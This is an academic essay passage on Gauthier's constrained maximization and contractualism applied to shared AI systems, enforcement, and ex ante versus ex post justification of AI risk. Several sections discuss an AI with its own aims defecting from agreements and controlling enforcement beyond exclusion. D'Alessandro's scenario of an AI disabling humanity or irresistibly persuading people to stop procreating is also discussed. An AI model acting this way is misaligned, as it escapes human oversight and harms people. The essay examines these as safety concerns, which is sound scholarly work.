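Gauthier's calculation takes r as given, as if Ada were joining a population whose members' dispositions were already fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that the calculation fits only this case, in which one person chooses and everyone else follows a fixed rule. If two rational people face each other, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

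Part of the difficulty shows up if Ada and Ben choose their dispositions at the same time, again with judgements that are right four times in five.

| (Ada, Ben) | Ben is constrained | Ben is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Ada is constrained | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.28, 0.44) |
| Ada is straightforward | (0.44, 0.28) | (0.33, 0.33) |

Ada does best to have the same disposition as Ben. Constraint is better for her only if she thinks the chance that he has chosen it is above one third. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Uzan-Milofsky reports that Gauthier came to think that a theory of rational cooperation should start from an assurance game instead of a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation is easier to sustain in an assurance game because neither person gains by abandoning it alone. Mutual cheating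 is stable in the same way, so Ada still needs a reason to expect Ben to choose constraint.

Uzan-Milofsky also objects that Gauthier says too little about how to exclude cheats. She imagines athletes who have all agreed not to take steroids. If one of them suspects a rival of breaking the agreement, he cannot take steroids against that rival and stay clean against everyone else. Ada would have a similar problem if she shared the AI with nine others and suspected only Ben, because retraining it in response would affect all of them. Exclusion can also be expensive, as it would be to keep cheats from using a road or a lighthouse. If society needs a costly system for excluding people, Gauthier has replaced Hobbes's enforcer with something rather similar.

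A deeper objection is that a disposition can be worth having without being worth acting on. In Parfit's example, a man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational so that a robber's threats won't work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. In another example, a rich eccentric pays a woman a fortune to become disposed, for one evening, to tear out some of her hair whenever she hears a certain word. She should take the money, but it is already hers when she hears the word, so it is hard to see why she should hurt herself.

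Gauthier's defenders can point out that the eccentric pays whether or not she later tears out her hair, whereas people let Ada into agreements because they expect her to keep them. If they could always tell whether she would, she could not get the benefits of the disposition without acting on it. Still, once Ben has done his part, Ada already has those benefits, and she would gain by cheating.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier thought that when a plan serves a person's aims better than any alternative, it can be rational to carry out each step, even steps that look like mistakes at the time. Edward McClennen, in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, connected Gauthier's view with his own idea of a resolute chooser, who makes a plan and sticks to it. Most game theorists don't think the theory of rationality needs to change. If Ada can choose how she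 will deliberate, they treat that choice as an earlier move in a larger game. She has good reason to bind herself if she can, but that gives her no reason to keep a promise she turns out to be free to break.

Gauthier also thought that a truly just person has feelings that make her want to do what is just for its own sake. That may well explain many people's behavior. Uzan-Milofsky doubts that rational calculation alone could produce such feelings, and the Foole starts without them.

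Even if it is rational to keep a bargain one has made, nobody made the bargain from which Gauthier derives his principles. Contractarians who treat the bargain as a thought experiment accept this, but Hobbes's Foole can grant that the resulting principles are fair and still ask why he should follow them when doing so leaves him worse off. People would have signed many contracts in circumstances that never arose, and they have no reason to carry out most of them.

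Gauthier replied in 2013 that a real bargaining session is impossible, and that following the principles it would produce brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. This is an attractive ideal, but someone who only wants to do well for himself need not share it. The threat of exclusion gives him a reason to follow whatever rules other people actually check, which may not be the principles the bargain would produce. Ada and Ben can avoid this objection by signing a real agreement, but that probably isn't possible for a developer whose AI has millions of principals.

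### Programs that can read each other

A programmer can choose a program's dispositions, though it may be unclear whether a person can choose her own. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson used players that are computer programs and can read and run one another's code before they move. In principle, this could raise p and lower q, since a program could identify another's disposition from its code.

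If each program runs the other to find out what it will do, neither may ever finish. Some pairs of programs also have no consistent outcome, for example if one copies its opponent's move and the other does the opposite. Danielson built an approximate constrained maximizer that cooperates with copies of itself. He also built an approximate "reciprocal cooperator", which cooperates only if the other program would respond to cooperation by cooperating and to cheating by cheating. With Ada and Ben's payoffs, these programs score as follows.

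| Opponent | Constrained maximizer gets | Reciprocal cooperator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Always cheats | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A copy of itself | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| The other conditional program | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Always cooperates | 2/3 | 1 |

The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well against every opponent here, and better against the one that always cooperates, because it defects against that opponent. This counts against the hope that self-interest leads to morality. A self-interested designer would choose the program that exploits unconditional cooperators, which is the kind of treatment Scanlon's test is meant to rule out.

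Programs can avoid endless loops by comparing code. Suppose Ada's program cooperates if Ben's code is identical to its own, and cheats otherwise. Ben gets 2/3 if he submits a copy and at most 1/3 if he submits anything else, so a copy is his best reply. Between copies, p is 1 and q is 0. But Ada's program will cheat even if Ben's differs by a single comma, so two developers who both want cooperation will fail to get it unless they choose exactly the same code.

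A large neural network is also much harder to predict by reading it than one of Danielson's short programs. And Ada needs to know that Ben is running the program she has read. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals because they often have to deliberate in public before they act. If so, governments that agree to share an AI could start with a higher p than two strangers would, although governments can also deliberate in secret.

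Agents can also learn about one another from behaviour. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) studies agents that model each other's minds and contrasts them with simple strategies such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and retaliates against cheating. Better models of other agents should help constrained maximizers find one another. Their effect on q is less certain, because a cheat could use the same ability to find people who are easy to exploit.

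### When the AI carries out the deal

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described two artillerymen who have to hold a mountain pass. Each is safer running away, whatever the other does, but if both run, the enemy will capture them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts, they could solve their problem by chaining each other to the gun.

A shared AI might do the same for Ada and Ben. If it pursues the value target they agreed on, and neither of them can change that target alone, attempts to cheat fail, so they no longer need to judge each other's character.

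In Gauthier's terms, q falls towards zero. With Ada and Ben's payoffs, his condition before the division by q was equivalent to rp > q(1 + r). If q is 0, this holds whenever there are some constrained maximizers who sometimes cooperate. If only one person in a hundred is a constrained maximizer, and any two of them cooperate half the time they meet, they will still do better than cheats as long as q is below about half a percent. Straightforward maximizers could safely sign the agreement too, since nobody needs a special disposition to keep a deal they cannot break.

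Enforcement by a shared AI makes cooperation easier, but it also weakens Gauthier's case for a fair starting point. If an AI can hold the freed slaves in his story to terms that reflect their earlier coercion, the masters no longer need their willing compliance. Likewise, Ben need not worry that Ada will resent an agreement that rewards his raids. Reliable enforcement also leads people in Binmore's original position to choose the utilitarian outcome.

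### Before the AI is running

An AI cannot enforce the promises Ada and Ben make about building it. David Hume described a similar problem with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by helping each other harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later would have to help first, but he doesn't because he expects no help in return once his neighbour's corn is in. Both lose their harvests. Ada will be just as reluctant to hand over her computing power first if Ben could keep it.

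Ada and Ben might be able to design the project so that Ben has no reason to hold back his half of the hardware after Ada contributes hers. Suppose the AI needs both halves, and Ada's half is useless to Ben without the AI. Once she has contributed, he gets 2/3 by contributing his half and only 1/3 by holding it back. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that rational players have no trouble cooperating in a stag hunt when one moves after the other. If Ben could put her hardware to some profitable use of his own, they would need an existing enforcer, such as a court, and two governments would have more trouble finding one.

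The problem gets worse if the principals have to give something up to make the shared AI safe. The philosopher Philip Pettit described cases where one cheat can leave everyone else worse off than if nobody had cooperated. His main example is disarmament. Similarly, if nine principals shut down their own AIs to rely on a shared one, and a tenth secretly keeps his, he may be able to dominate the rest. Each principal therefore has a reason to wait until the others have shut theirs down.

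### Who can change it later

The artillerymen's chain works only as long as neither of them has the key. Similarly, if Ben can retrain the AI alone, Ada still depends on his restraint. If a company can retrain it without asking either of them, they both depend on the company's restraint.

Hobbes accepted something like this dependence. In his theory, people hand a sovereign their right to settle their own disputes and most of their right to defend themselves. Jean Hampton, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia cites, called this an "alienation contract". The subjects make the covenant with one another, and the sovereign promises them nothing, so they can't accuse him of breaking it. Hobbes thought this worth accepting because life without a sovereign would be so terrible. The encyclopedia comments that if the starting point is bad enough, contractarian reasoning may legitimize totalitarian rule.

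Ada and Ben could require that both consent to any change, so that neither holds the sovereign's position. But then, as under Buchanan's unanimity rule, whoever did well from the original terms could block a new bargain. Or they could make the target impossible for anyone to change. This would protect them from each other and from the company, but it would make their mistakes permanent. If Ada developed her painful illness after they had locked in a compromise, the AI would keep working on Ben's films.

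A human sovereign relies on soldiers and officials, and his subjects are protected by the possibility that these people will refuse his orders. An AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would make an agreement more secure, whether the agreement was good or bad.

### Whether it does what they agreed

Developers may try to give an AI one value target and end up with another. Ada and Ben would then have an enforcer that cannot be bribed or intimidated, but it would enforce something they never agreed to.

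Ada and Ben's agreement will also have gaps, since they cannot foresee every situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI will generally have to fill such gaps by working out what the parties would have agreed to. Ada and Ben may disagree about whether the AI has done this correctly. Hobbes would have left the final judgement to the sovereign. If Ada and Ben leave it to the AI, they have no independent way to tell a reasonable interpretation from a mistake.

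The Foole's question applies to the AI too, if it has aims of its own. Gauthier's argument gives little reassurance here, because it relies on cheats being fairly easy to recognize and needing other people's cooperation. A very capable AI might be hard to read and do nearly as well alone. The condition becomes harder to meet as cooperation becomes less valuable. With half the population constrained, p/q has to exceed 3 if people get 1/3 without cooperating, and 15 if they get 0.6. An AI that controlled the enforcement system would be in an even stronger position, because nobody could exclude it. Its developers would have to give it a reason to keep the agreement other than the fear of losing partners.

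Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor an arrangement less like a sovereign, in which many AI systems each follow norms suited to their roles. They think good norms and institutions stabilize cooperation by making it less worthwhile to cheat or withdraw, so AI systems that comply with cooperative norms, "and perhaps even" enforce them, would make conflict less likely. They object to a single AI planner for all of humanity partly because it would centralize immense power and might impose its creators' values on everyone else.

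On this model, Ben's personal assistant would refuse to help him retrain the shared AI. That would protect Ada to the extent that Ben needed an AI's help to cheat. It would also mean that no one system decided everything. However, each assistant would have an owner or developer who might want to change it, so many more systems would need protection from tampering. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention enforcement only briefly and don't explain how to prevent such tampering. They do call for democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI systems, which would still let people overrule the enforcer.

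### Terms that last and terms that people can justify

Suppose all these problems are solved and a reliable, tamper-proof AI enforces the agreement Ada signed after Ben's raids. A contractualist will say that the AI makes the terms last but doesn't make them easier to justify to Ada, because her complaint about the raids is as strong as before.

Contractualists have their own reasons to want enforcement. Scanlon counts people's need for assurance among the reasons that bear on a principle, and a rule against secret retraining gives Ada little assurance if Ben can ignore it. It is hard to see how anyone could reasonably reject enforcing such a rule. But enforcement also imposes burdens. Someone who signs an ordinary contract under pressure may later be able to break it, renegotiate it or leave. If the AI prevents all three, she has a stronger objection to unfair terms because she must live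 with them for longer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly suggest that an agreement needs more than mutual benefit, and that an AI's goals should be justified to each stakeholder on grounds that no one can reasonably reject. They add that if people use the AI to exercise power over others, its standards should be legitimate as well as fair.

This matters most for people who were not part of the deal. Dana is severely disabled, had nothing to bargain with, and did not sign Ada and Ben's agreement. While Ada and Ben carried it out themselves, either might have taken pity on her and let her carers use an hour of their AI's time, but an AI that enforced the agreement strictly would refuse her carers that hour.

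## Risky AI policies: justified beforehand or by results?

So far Ada and Ben have known what their AI will do under each agreement, but a company that releases an AI system to millions of people knows only the odds. It can be almost sure that the system will badly harm somebody, for example by missing a tumour, without knowing whom. Contractualists want the company to justify the release to each person, and its success can depend on whether it does so before or after people learn how the system has affected them.

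Ex ante contractualism measures a person's complaint by her prospects, so it discounts a harm by how unlikely she is to suffer it. Ex post contractualism measures complaints by what people end up suffering. On this view, if somebody is going to die because of a policy, the company has to answer a complaint against death, even though nobody can say yet whose complaint it is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who benefits from cars all his life until a careful driver kills him while he is walking his dog. If his early death outweighs those benefits, he would have been better off in a city without cars, and nobody else would lose as much from a ban on driving as he lost without one. An ex post view that compared only these losses would prohibit driving, along with almost every other useful activity. Hardly any harm is certain in advance, since even someone who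 aims a gun at another person and pulls the trigger may have forgotten to load it. Contractualists would therefore have little left to address if they dealt only with certain harm and left risk to the utilitarians.

### A million users

Suppose a million people each gain 5 units from an AI system that manages their appointments and medication. Each also faces a separate one-in-a-million risk that an error will kill them, which counts as a loss of 1,000,000 units. (These units, unlike Ada's and Ben's, are comparable between people.) Each user's expected loss is 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1, so everyone can expect a net gain of 4, and no one has a reason to object beforehand.

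The chance that all users survive is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one dies is about 63 percent. A user who dies loses about 1,000,000, while nobody would lose more than 5 if the company cancelled the release. If the policy is judged by its results, the victim's complaint against the release therefore outweighs anyone's complaint against cancelling it.

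An ex post contractualist still has to decide how to treat the 37 percent chance that no one is harmed. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, develops what he takes to be the best answer. He ranks the users in each possible outcome from worst off to best off, then multiplies the complaint of "the worst-off user", who may be a different person in each outcome, by the chance that this user is harmed. Here the worst-off user's complaint is about 0.632 × 1,000,000, or 632,000, which is still far more than 5.

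The company can expect one death in every row of the next table, but the risk falls in different ways.

| Who bears the risk | Each user's expected net gain | Chance that anyone dies | Worst-off user's discounted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user separately | 4 | 63% | 632,000 |
| One known user | 5, but −999,995 for the victim | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| One user, picked by a random draw | 4 | 100% | 1,000,000 |
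| All users together | 4 | 1 in a million | 1 |

The known user might be a patient with a rare condition that the system is certain to treat wrongly. Ex ante contractualism forbids the release because she expects to lose 999,995 from it, while no one else would give up more than 5 without it. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve the release, since the others gain almost 5,000,000 in total.

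In the last row, a fault has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone at once. Each user's prospects are the same as in the first row, so the ex ante view treats the two cases alike. Under the ex post view with discounting, the worst-off user's complaint shrinks to 1, which is less than the 5 that each user gains. This view therefore allows a system that might kill a million people but forbids one that will probably kill one or two.

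### The case for judging beforehand

Johann Frick gave the best-known defence of the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) sets out Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines. The first saves them all but paralyses one leg of each child. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. The third fully protects 999,000 children but is useless for the other 1,000, whose names the doctors know.

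Frick prefers the second vaccine to the first, and the first to the third. An ex post contractualist would choose the first, because about a thousand children will die under either of the others. Frick objects that this reasoning treats the thousand unlucky children under the second vaccine the same as the thousand under the third, who never had a chance of surviving.

His argument starts with a single child, Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine gives her 8 and the second an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. A doctor who cared only about Ann would give her the second. Now add another child in the same position, whose risk is independent of Ann's. The doctor should make the same choice for him, and doing so doesn't change Ann's prospects. The same is true of each child added, up to the millionth. Afterwards, the doctor can truthfully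 tell each family that the choice was in their own child's interest. Scanlon favoured ex post judgement in 1998 but has since changed his mind, and Rüger notes that Scanlon credits an earlier version of Frick's article.

James (2012) describes the choice as a dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*. If contractualists allow objections based on actual outcomes, they can hardly justify the risks that most public policies create. If they look only at expected outcomes, it becomes unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis. The second problem arises in three rows of the table, where everybody has the same prospects and ex ante contractualism always agrees with cost-benefit analysis. The two can disagree when prospects are unequal, as in the second row. That may be enough to keep ex ante contractualism distinctive, because AI risks are seldom equal. For instance,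 a diagnostic system trained mainly on one population's records will probably make more mistakes with everyone else.

Some people bear a risk without benefiting from it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jeb is an Amish farmer who wants none of the benefits of modern life and dies when debris falls from a passing aeroplane. Similarly, a person who doesn't use the AI system could still die from its errors. His expected loss is 1, which is less than the 4 each user would lose if the company withdrew the system, so his objection is weaker than theirs if only the size of the loss counts. He can also object that other people are endangering him for their own convenience. The encyclopedia suggests that contractualists defend a broader principle, which lets everyone pursue their own aims even when this puts others at slight risk. Jeb benefits from this principle because it protects his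 way of life too. This reply is weaker when a few companies impose nearly all of the risk and the person at risk imposes almost none.

Sophia Reibetanz argued for the ex post side in 1998. In her example, a hundred people work in a field that contains an unexploded mine. Only one other person, Z, can disarm it, and doing so will certainly give Z pneumonia. If Z refuses, the mine will seriously injure one worker, a harm ten times as bad as pneumonia. Each worker has a one percent chance of being injured, so each has an ex ante complaint a tenth as strong as Z's. On the ex ante view, Z could therefore refuse, which seems wrong when everyone knows that somebody will suffer the much greater harm.

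Reibetanz lets the decision-maker consider the eventual victim's complaint only if there is certain to be a victim. Steuwer, following Michael Otsuka, finds this arbitrary. If a coin toss decides which of two people gets hurt, the tiny chance that the coin lands on its edge and neither does would be enough to exclude the victim's complaint. In the example of the million users, the complaint would count if one user was sure to die, but not if the chance was 99.9 percent. Discounting the complaint avoids this sudden jump, though it also produces the odd verdict about the shared risk.

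### Known and unknown victims

Rüger's main objection to Frick relies on a case in which a villain holds twenty-six hostages, each in a glass box. One box is made of ordinary glass and the others of heavy glass. You have to choose whether he fires at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other twenty-five, permanently disfiguring those hostages with flying splinters and lowering each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist would say you should save her.

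Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in which. If the villain shoots the person in the ordinary box, each hostage's expected well-being is 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, it is (25 × 9.5 + 10)/26, or about 9.52. Letting one hostage die is in everyone's interest beforehand, so on the ex ante view you should do so. Rüger finds no reason why it should matter whether you can see into the boxes.

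The number of hostages also matters. With twenty instead of twenty-six, the calculation gives the opposite result and the person in the ordinary box lives. Rüger calls this the kind of aggregation that contractualism was supposed to avoid. Frick calls it "counting the numbers without aggregating", since more hostages improve each person's own odds. That describes the arithmetic accurately, but the person in the ordinary box faces death to spare other people a much smaller harm.

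The objection also suggests that AI developers have an incentive not to test their systems. If a company learns from a test which ten users its system will kill, those users have overwhelming complaints, whereas without the test they have only small ones. Frick partly blocks this incentive by allowing ignorance as an excuse only when there are justifiable limits on what the decision-maker can spend to find out more. A company could not justify skipping a cheap test, but it might justify skipping one that cost more than the whole project.

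Steuwer thinks the company should consider the hidden victims even if it cannot identify them. His version of ex ante contractualism uses objective chances, meaning how likely the harm really is given the facts about a person, known or unknown. On this view, someone with a gene that makes a vaccine lethal is doomed as soon as the doctor decides to use it, so she has a full complaint against death. Someone who dies because of a truly random process is merely luckless, because she had a good chance of surviving. If nobody's chance of dying in that process was more than one in a million, each person's complaint is discounted by that chance.

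Steuwer supports the distinction with a wartime story of doubtful authenticity. Pilots at a base in the South Pacific had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Planes carrying more bombs and less fuel could have done the same work with half the pilots, who would certainly have died, while the other half stayed home. That would have raised the average chance of survival to one in two, but the base rejected the idea. Steuwer thinks the plan would have been just as objectionable if nobody had known which planes lacked fuel.

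His view would be demanding for software. If a program always gives the same answer to the same medical record, and the records already exist, then the patients it will misdiagnose are doomed in his sense. Chance would play a larger part in road accidents, which depend on who happens to be crossing at a given moment. Rüger objects that truly random events may not exist, and agrees with Frick that the distinction between doom and chance makes no moral difference.

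Ossenkopp (2026), in *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*, traces the problem to links between people's outcomes. If a vaccine poses a separate risk to each person, nobody's safety depends on anyone else's bad luck. If it kills exactly the ten people who have a certain gene, their interests conflict with everyone else's, and not knowing who has the gene only hides the conflict. Ossenkopp proposes a version of the ex ante view that takes account of such links. This diagnosis explains what the opaque boxes conceal without relying on random events. But it gives no reason to worry about the shared risk, because the users live or die together and so have no conflict.

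Ex ante contractualism can also give known victims too much priority. In another of Frick's examples, a mining company can either rescue Jones, who is trapped and will otherwise die, or spend the money on safety work that would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 percent for each of a hundred other miners. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones, because none of the hundred has a complaint as strong as his. With a thousand other miners, the safety work would save about twenty. Frick admits that at some number like this we should let Jones die, and that we need principles from outside contractualism to explain why. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could use the same principles to deal with their own hard cases.

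### When everyone shares the risk

Steuwer uses a case like the last row of the table against the ex post view. Defenders of the ex post view often accuse the ex ante view of neglecting "statistical" victims, people who will certainly exist but whom nobody can identify. They want to treat two policies with the same number of expected deaths as equally hard to justify, but they also need to discount complaints when it is uncertain whether anyone will die. They cannot do both, because when the risk is shared, the expected number of deaths is still one but the discounted complaint falls from 632,000 to 1.

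If they added up the million small complaints, they would also have to add up the million benefits of 5, which would amount to a cost-benefit analysis. They would also have trouble explaining why football viewers may not add up their complaints against Jones in Scanlon's transmitter room. One could answer that a small risk of death differs in kind from a spoiled match. Steuwer replies that the ex ante contractualist can give the same answer, which removes much of the reason for preferring the ex post view.

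Discounting also makes the verdict depend on who decides. In Steuwer's example, every Californian will lose a finger because of polluted groundwater, and a chemical that prevents this has a one-in-forty-million chance of killing each of them. The chance of at least one death is about 63 percent in the whole state but only about 1 percent in Santa Barbara County. The state government might therefore have to refuse the chemical while every small county could use it, even though the effect on each resident would be the same. In the AI example, the chance of a death in a household of four is about four in a million, so the discounted complaint is about 4, less than the 5 that each member gains. The company could therefore install the system one household at a time but could not release it to the whole city.

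A simpler reason to treat the shared risk differently is that most people care what happens to others. The table assumes that a user's own death is all she stands to lose. If she would count the death of everyone she knows as five times as bad as her own, her loss in the shared disaster is 6,000,000, and her expected loss is 6 instead of 1. She then has an ex ante complaint, even though she would have accepted the separate risks. Scanlon's theory can probably treat the loss of her family as a personal reason, but Gauthier's cannot because it excludes preferences about what happens to others.

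Even so, neither view gives much weight to the losses from human extinction beyond those to people alive today. With eight billion users, a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and each person's prospects are no worse than before. Anyone who thinks this risk is worse than 8,000 expected deaths needs the impersonal reasons that Parfit wanted Scanlon to allow.

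### What a contractarian would sign

Contractarians judge risks beforehand by construction, because their parties bargain over expected utility. Gauthier's rule gives Ada and Ben 66.7 each by means of a lottery with a one-sixth chance that the AI serves only Ada. If they hold the lottery once and Ben loses, he gets nothing for as long as the AI runs. Under Gauthier's rule he has no complaint, since he accepted a prospect worth 66.7. An ex post contractualist would ask what one could say to him then. (Holding the lottery every morning would spare them most of this problem, because each would soon get close to the average.)

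Binmore is a partial exception, since his parties can demand another toss.

The million users would all sign, since each expects to gain 4. The known victim would refuse, as ex ante contractualism says she may, but only if the others need her signature. The person who doesn't use the system has an expected loss of 1. If the company can release it without asking him, his fallback is −1, and if he is self-interested, he would accept half a unit to drop his opposition. He would still be worse off than if the company had never built the system. Gauthier's proviso would reset his fallback to 0, so the company would have to offer him at least 1. It could easily do so, since its users expect to gain 4,000,000 between them. A contractualist reaches the same result without the proviso, because she compares the release with no release from the start.

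### Automated cars and ambulances

Suppose human drivers kill forty people a year in a city of a million, and automated cars would kill about ten. If the risk falls evenly, switching to automated cars cuts each resident's yearly chance of dying from 4 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, so nobody has an ex ante complaint. An ex post contractualist can also accept the switch. The ten people killed by automated cars would have a complaint, but so would the forty killed by human drivers, and Scanlon now lets equal burdens counterbalance one another. Some of the ten would have survived with human drivers, but that does not make their complaints stronger than those of the forty.

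The verdict changes if the cars are bad at recognizing wheelchairs. Suppose wheelchair users' risk rises from 4 to 8 in 100,000 while everyone else's falls to 1. A wheelchair user can then complain of an extra risk of 4 in 100,000 from automated cars, and anyone else can complain of an extra risk of 3 in 100,000 from keeping human drivers. The ex ante contractualist compares single complaints, so she rejects the cars, even though they would save about thirty lives a year. She should look for a third option, such as limiting the cars to places where they can detect wheelchairs reliably.

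Two ambulance policies described by the philosopher Frances Kamm raise a different problem. The first lets ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. The second forbids drivers to brake for a pedestrian when the delay would kill the five patients on board. Many people accept the first policy and reject the second, although a pedestrian's prospects could be the same under both. Some contractualists therefore combine the two views by judging the general policy beforehand, then asking whether following it is still justified when the driver can see whom she is about to hit.

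Human drivers would probably brake whatever the policy was, but an automated ambulance would do what its designers had chosen. Frick's Decomposition Test requires each action under a policy to be justifiable to everyone when someone performs it. He uses it to rule out a lottery that selects people for harmful medical experiments, even if the research improves everybody's prospects before the draw. It is less clear how the test applies to the ambulance, because the pedestrian will die if it doesn't brake and the five patients will die if it does. To justify braking, contractualists would also have to explain why it is worse to run someone over than to reach the hospital too late.

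### An AI that applies the theory itself

So far people have used the theory to judge an AI. An AI could also use it to decide what to do, which raises further risks. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that an AI guided by plausible moral principles may still be unsafe, meaning liable to cause undue harm, especially human extinction or another catastrophe. He thinks safety should come first when it conflicts with those principles, partly because extinction is irreversible and partly because developers can't be sure they have chosen the right ones.

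His argument about contractualism begins with a principle found in many contractualist and rights-based theories, that it is wrong to impose serious harm on people without their consent. Every human life contains serious harms, nobody can consent to being born, and people who never exist have no claim to be created. Some philosophers conclude that having children is wrong. An AI that accepted this conclusion might try to minimize the violations it expected to take part in. It could then have reason to disable humanity before people used it to help create billions of new lives. If it refused to commit violations along the way, it could still try to persuade people to stop having children, perhaps so skillfully that nobody could resist.

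The obvious reply is that people would reject any principle calling for their extinction. D'Alessandro answers that the force of this reply depends largely on which rejections the AI considers reasonable. If the AI is certain of its principles and thinks they imply that procreation is wrong, it may dismiss all disagreement as irrational. He also cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who found no obvious contractualist objection to voluntary extinction.

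This is a good argument against certainty in an AI, but a less convincing one against Scanlon's theory. Scanlon's test doesn't require actual consent, and a person who wants children has strong reasons of her own to reject a ban. The choice between judging a policy beforehand (ex ante) and by its results (ex post), which D'Alessandro doesn't discuss, also matters. If most lives are worth living, a child's prospects are good, so the child has no complaint ex ante. But some children will have terrible lives, and ex post their complaints could be stronger than anyone's wish to be a parent. An AI that judged ex post would therefore be more likely to reach the dangerous conclusion, at least if it treated being born as something a person could complain about.

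D'Alessandro makes a separate argument about non-aggregative theories, which deny that a harm to many people is worse than the same harm to one. Some supporters of these theories would toss a coin to decide whom to save, and others would weight the coin by the number of people on each side. Even with the weighted coin, a choice between losing half of humanity and losing all of it would end in extinction one time in three. This counts against John Taurek, who defended such a view in 1977, but not against Scanlon's current position, which favors saving the larger group.

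D'Alessandro points out that an AI forbidden to do anything that could cause a catastrophe could never act if it took the rule literally, because nearly every action has some chance of causing one. A probability threshold would let it act, but any particular threshold would be arbitrary. The AI would also need a way to choose when every option exceeded the threshold, so that it would pick a thousand deaths over extinction.

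### Catastrophic risk without consent

Developers who think their systems could kill everyone are already imposing a shared risk on people who haven't agreed to it. With smaller risks, a developer can give people a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes officials who have to remove hazardous waste from a city. They can warn everyone to stay indoors, knowing that some people will come to look and damage their lungs. Or they can work in secret, which will injure fewer people but give them no chance to avoid the harm. Contractualists prefer the warning, because people have reason to want control over the dangers they face and to object when officials treat them as unfit to hear the truth. The same reasons support warning labels and opt-outs for AI products, though no one can opt out of a catastrophe that kills everybody.

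In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) bases his argument on the prospects of people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ordinary ageing and disease, which superintelligence might cure. His models suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that the best strategy often involves moving quickly. Giving extra weight to people who are worse off favours moving even sooner.

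Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence would give everyone another 1,000 years if it went well. Launching it now would carry a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and waiting ten years would cut the risk to 5 percent. Dora is old and has five years to live. Eli is 20 and will certainly survive the wait.

| | Dora's expected years | Eli's expected years |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 800 | 800 |
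| Wait ten years | 5 | 960 |
| Complaint against the worse option | 795 | 160 |

If we compare single complaints, Dora's is stronger than Eli's, however many people are in his position. A utilitarian would wait if there were at least five people in Eli's position for each person in Dora's. Ex ante contractualism can therefore favour a faster launch than utilitarianism does, even though it sounds like the more cautious theory. The ex post view with discounting gives much the same answer, because the catastrophe would strike everyone together.

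Contractualists can resist this by arguing that Dora's complaint may differ in kind from Eli's, since she dies of old age if the developers wait, whereas they kill him if they launch and fail. A principle that lets people risk others' lives to extend their own gives everyone less security than one that limits how fast they may pursue a cure. This argument resembles Scanlon's for letting Grey keep his organs, and both depend on a judgement about how much security is worth.

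The surgery comparison also leaves out the consent that makes real surgery acceptable. A patient can refuse surgery and keep the years she has left, but Dora cannot have this operation without Eli having it too. Yet requiring everyone's actual consent would give each of eight billion people a veto, and by that standard nobody could have introduced cars or aeroplanes. Ex ante contractualists instead rely on hypothetical consent, meaning that a person would agree if she considered her own interests. Steuwer argues that such consent loses its force when she would give it only because she lacks information. This is a particular concern with AI because developers know much more about their systems than the people they put at risk.

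Some of those people object strongly. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and writes that the head of Anthropic has more influence than almost anyone over whether he lives to 65. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong, a critic expected people to cite its calculation to argue for speed and ignore what it leaves out. The reply was that the paper deliberately considers only one moral perspective, which might form part of a more plausible view.

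The disagreement is partly about probabilities. If the risk of launching now were 99.6 percent, Dora could expect only four more years, one fewer than if the developers waited. Self-interested bargainers would each use their own estimate, so an optimistic developer and an optimistic Dora could agree on a launch that Eli thought would kill him. If he had no power to stop them, his estimate would not affect the bargain. To justify the launch to him, they would have to show him evidence for their estimate and answer his.

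## Which tradition do current AI proposals follow?

Several researchers have proposed ways to choose an AI's principles when the people it affects disagree. Many call their approach contractualist, though some use the word to mean a bargain. We can tell which tradition a proposal belongs to by what its authors assume about the parties' motives, their starting point and the objections they may raise.

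### Public justification

Gabriel's 2020 paper on values and alignment shaped much of this literature. According to *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a later talk, the paper treats alignment as fundamentally a question of whether the procedure for choosing an AI's principles is fair. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argues that where egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI, systems must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes. He thinks this requires particular attention to the worst-off.

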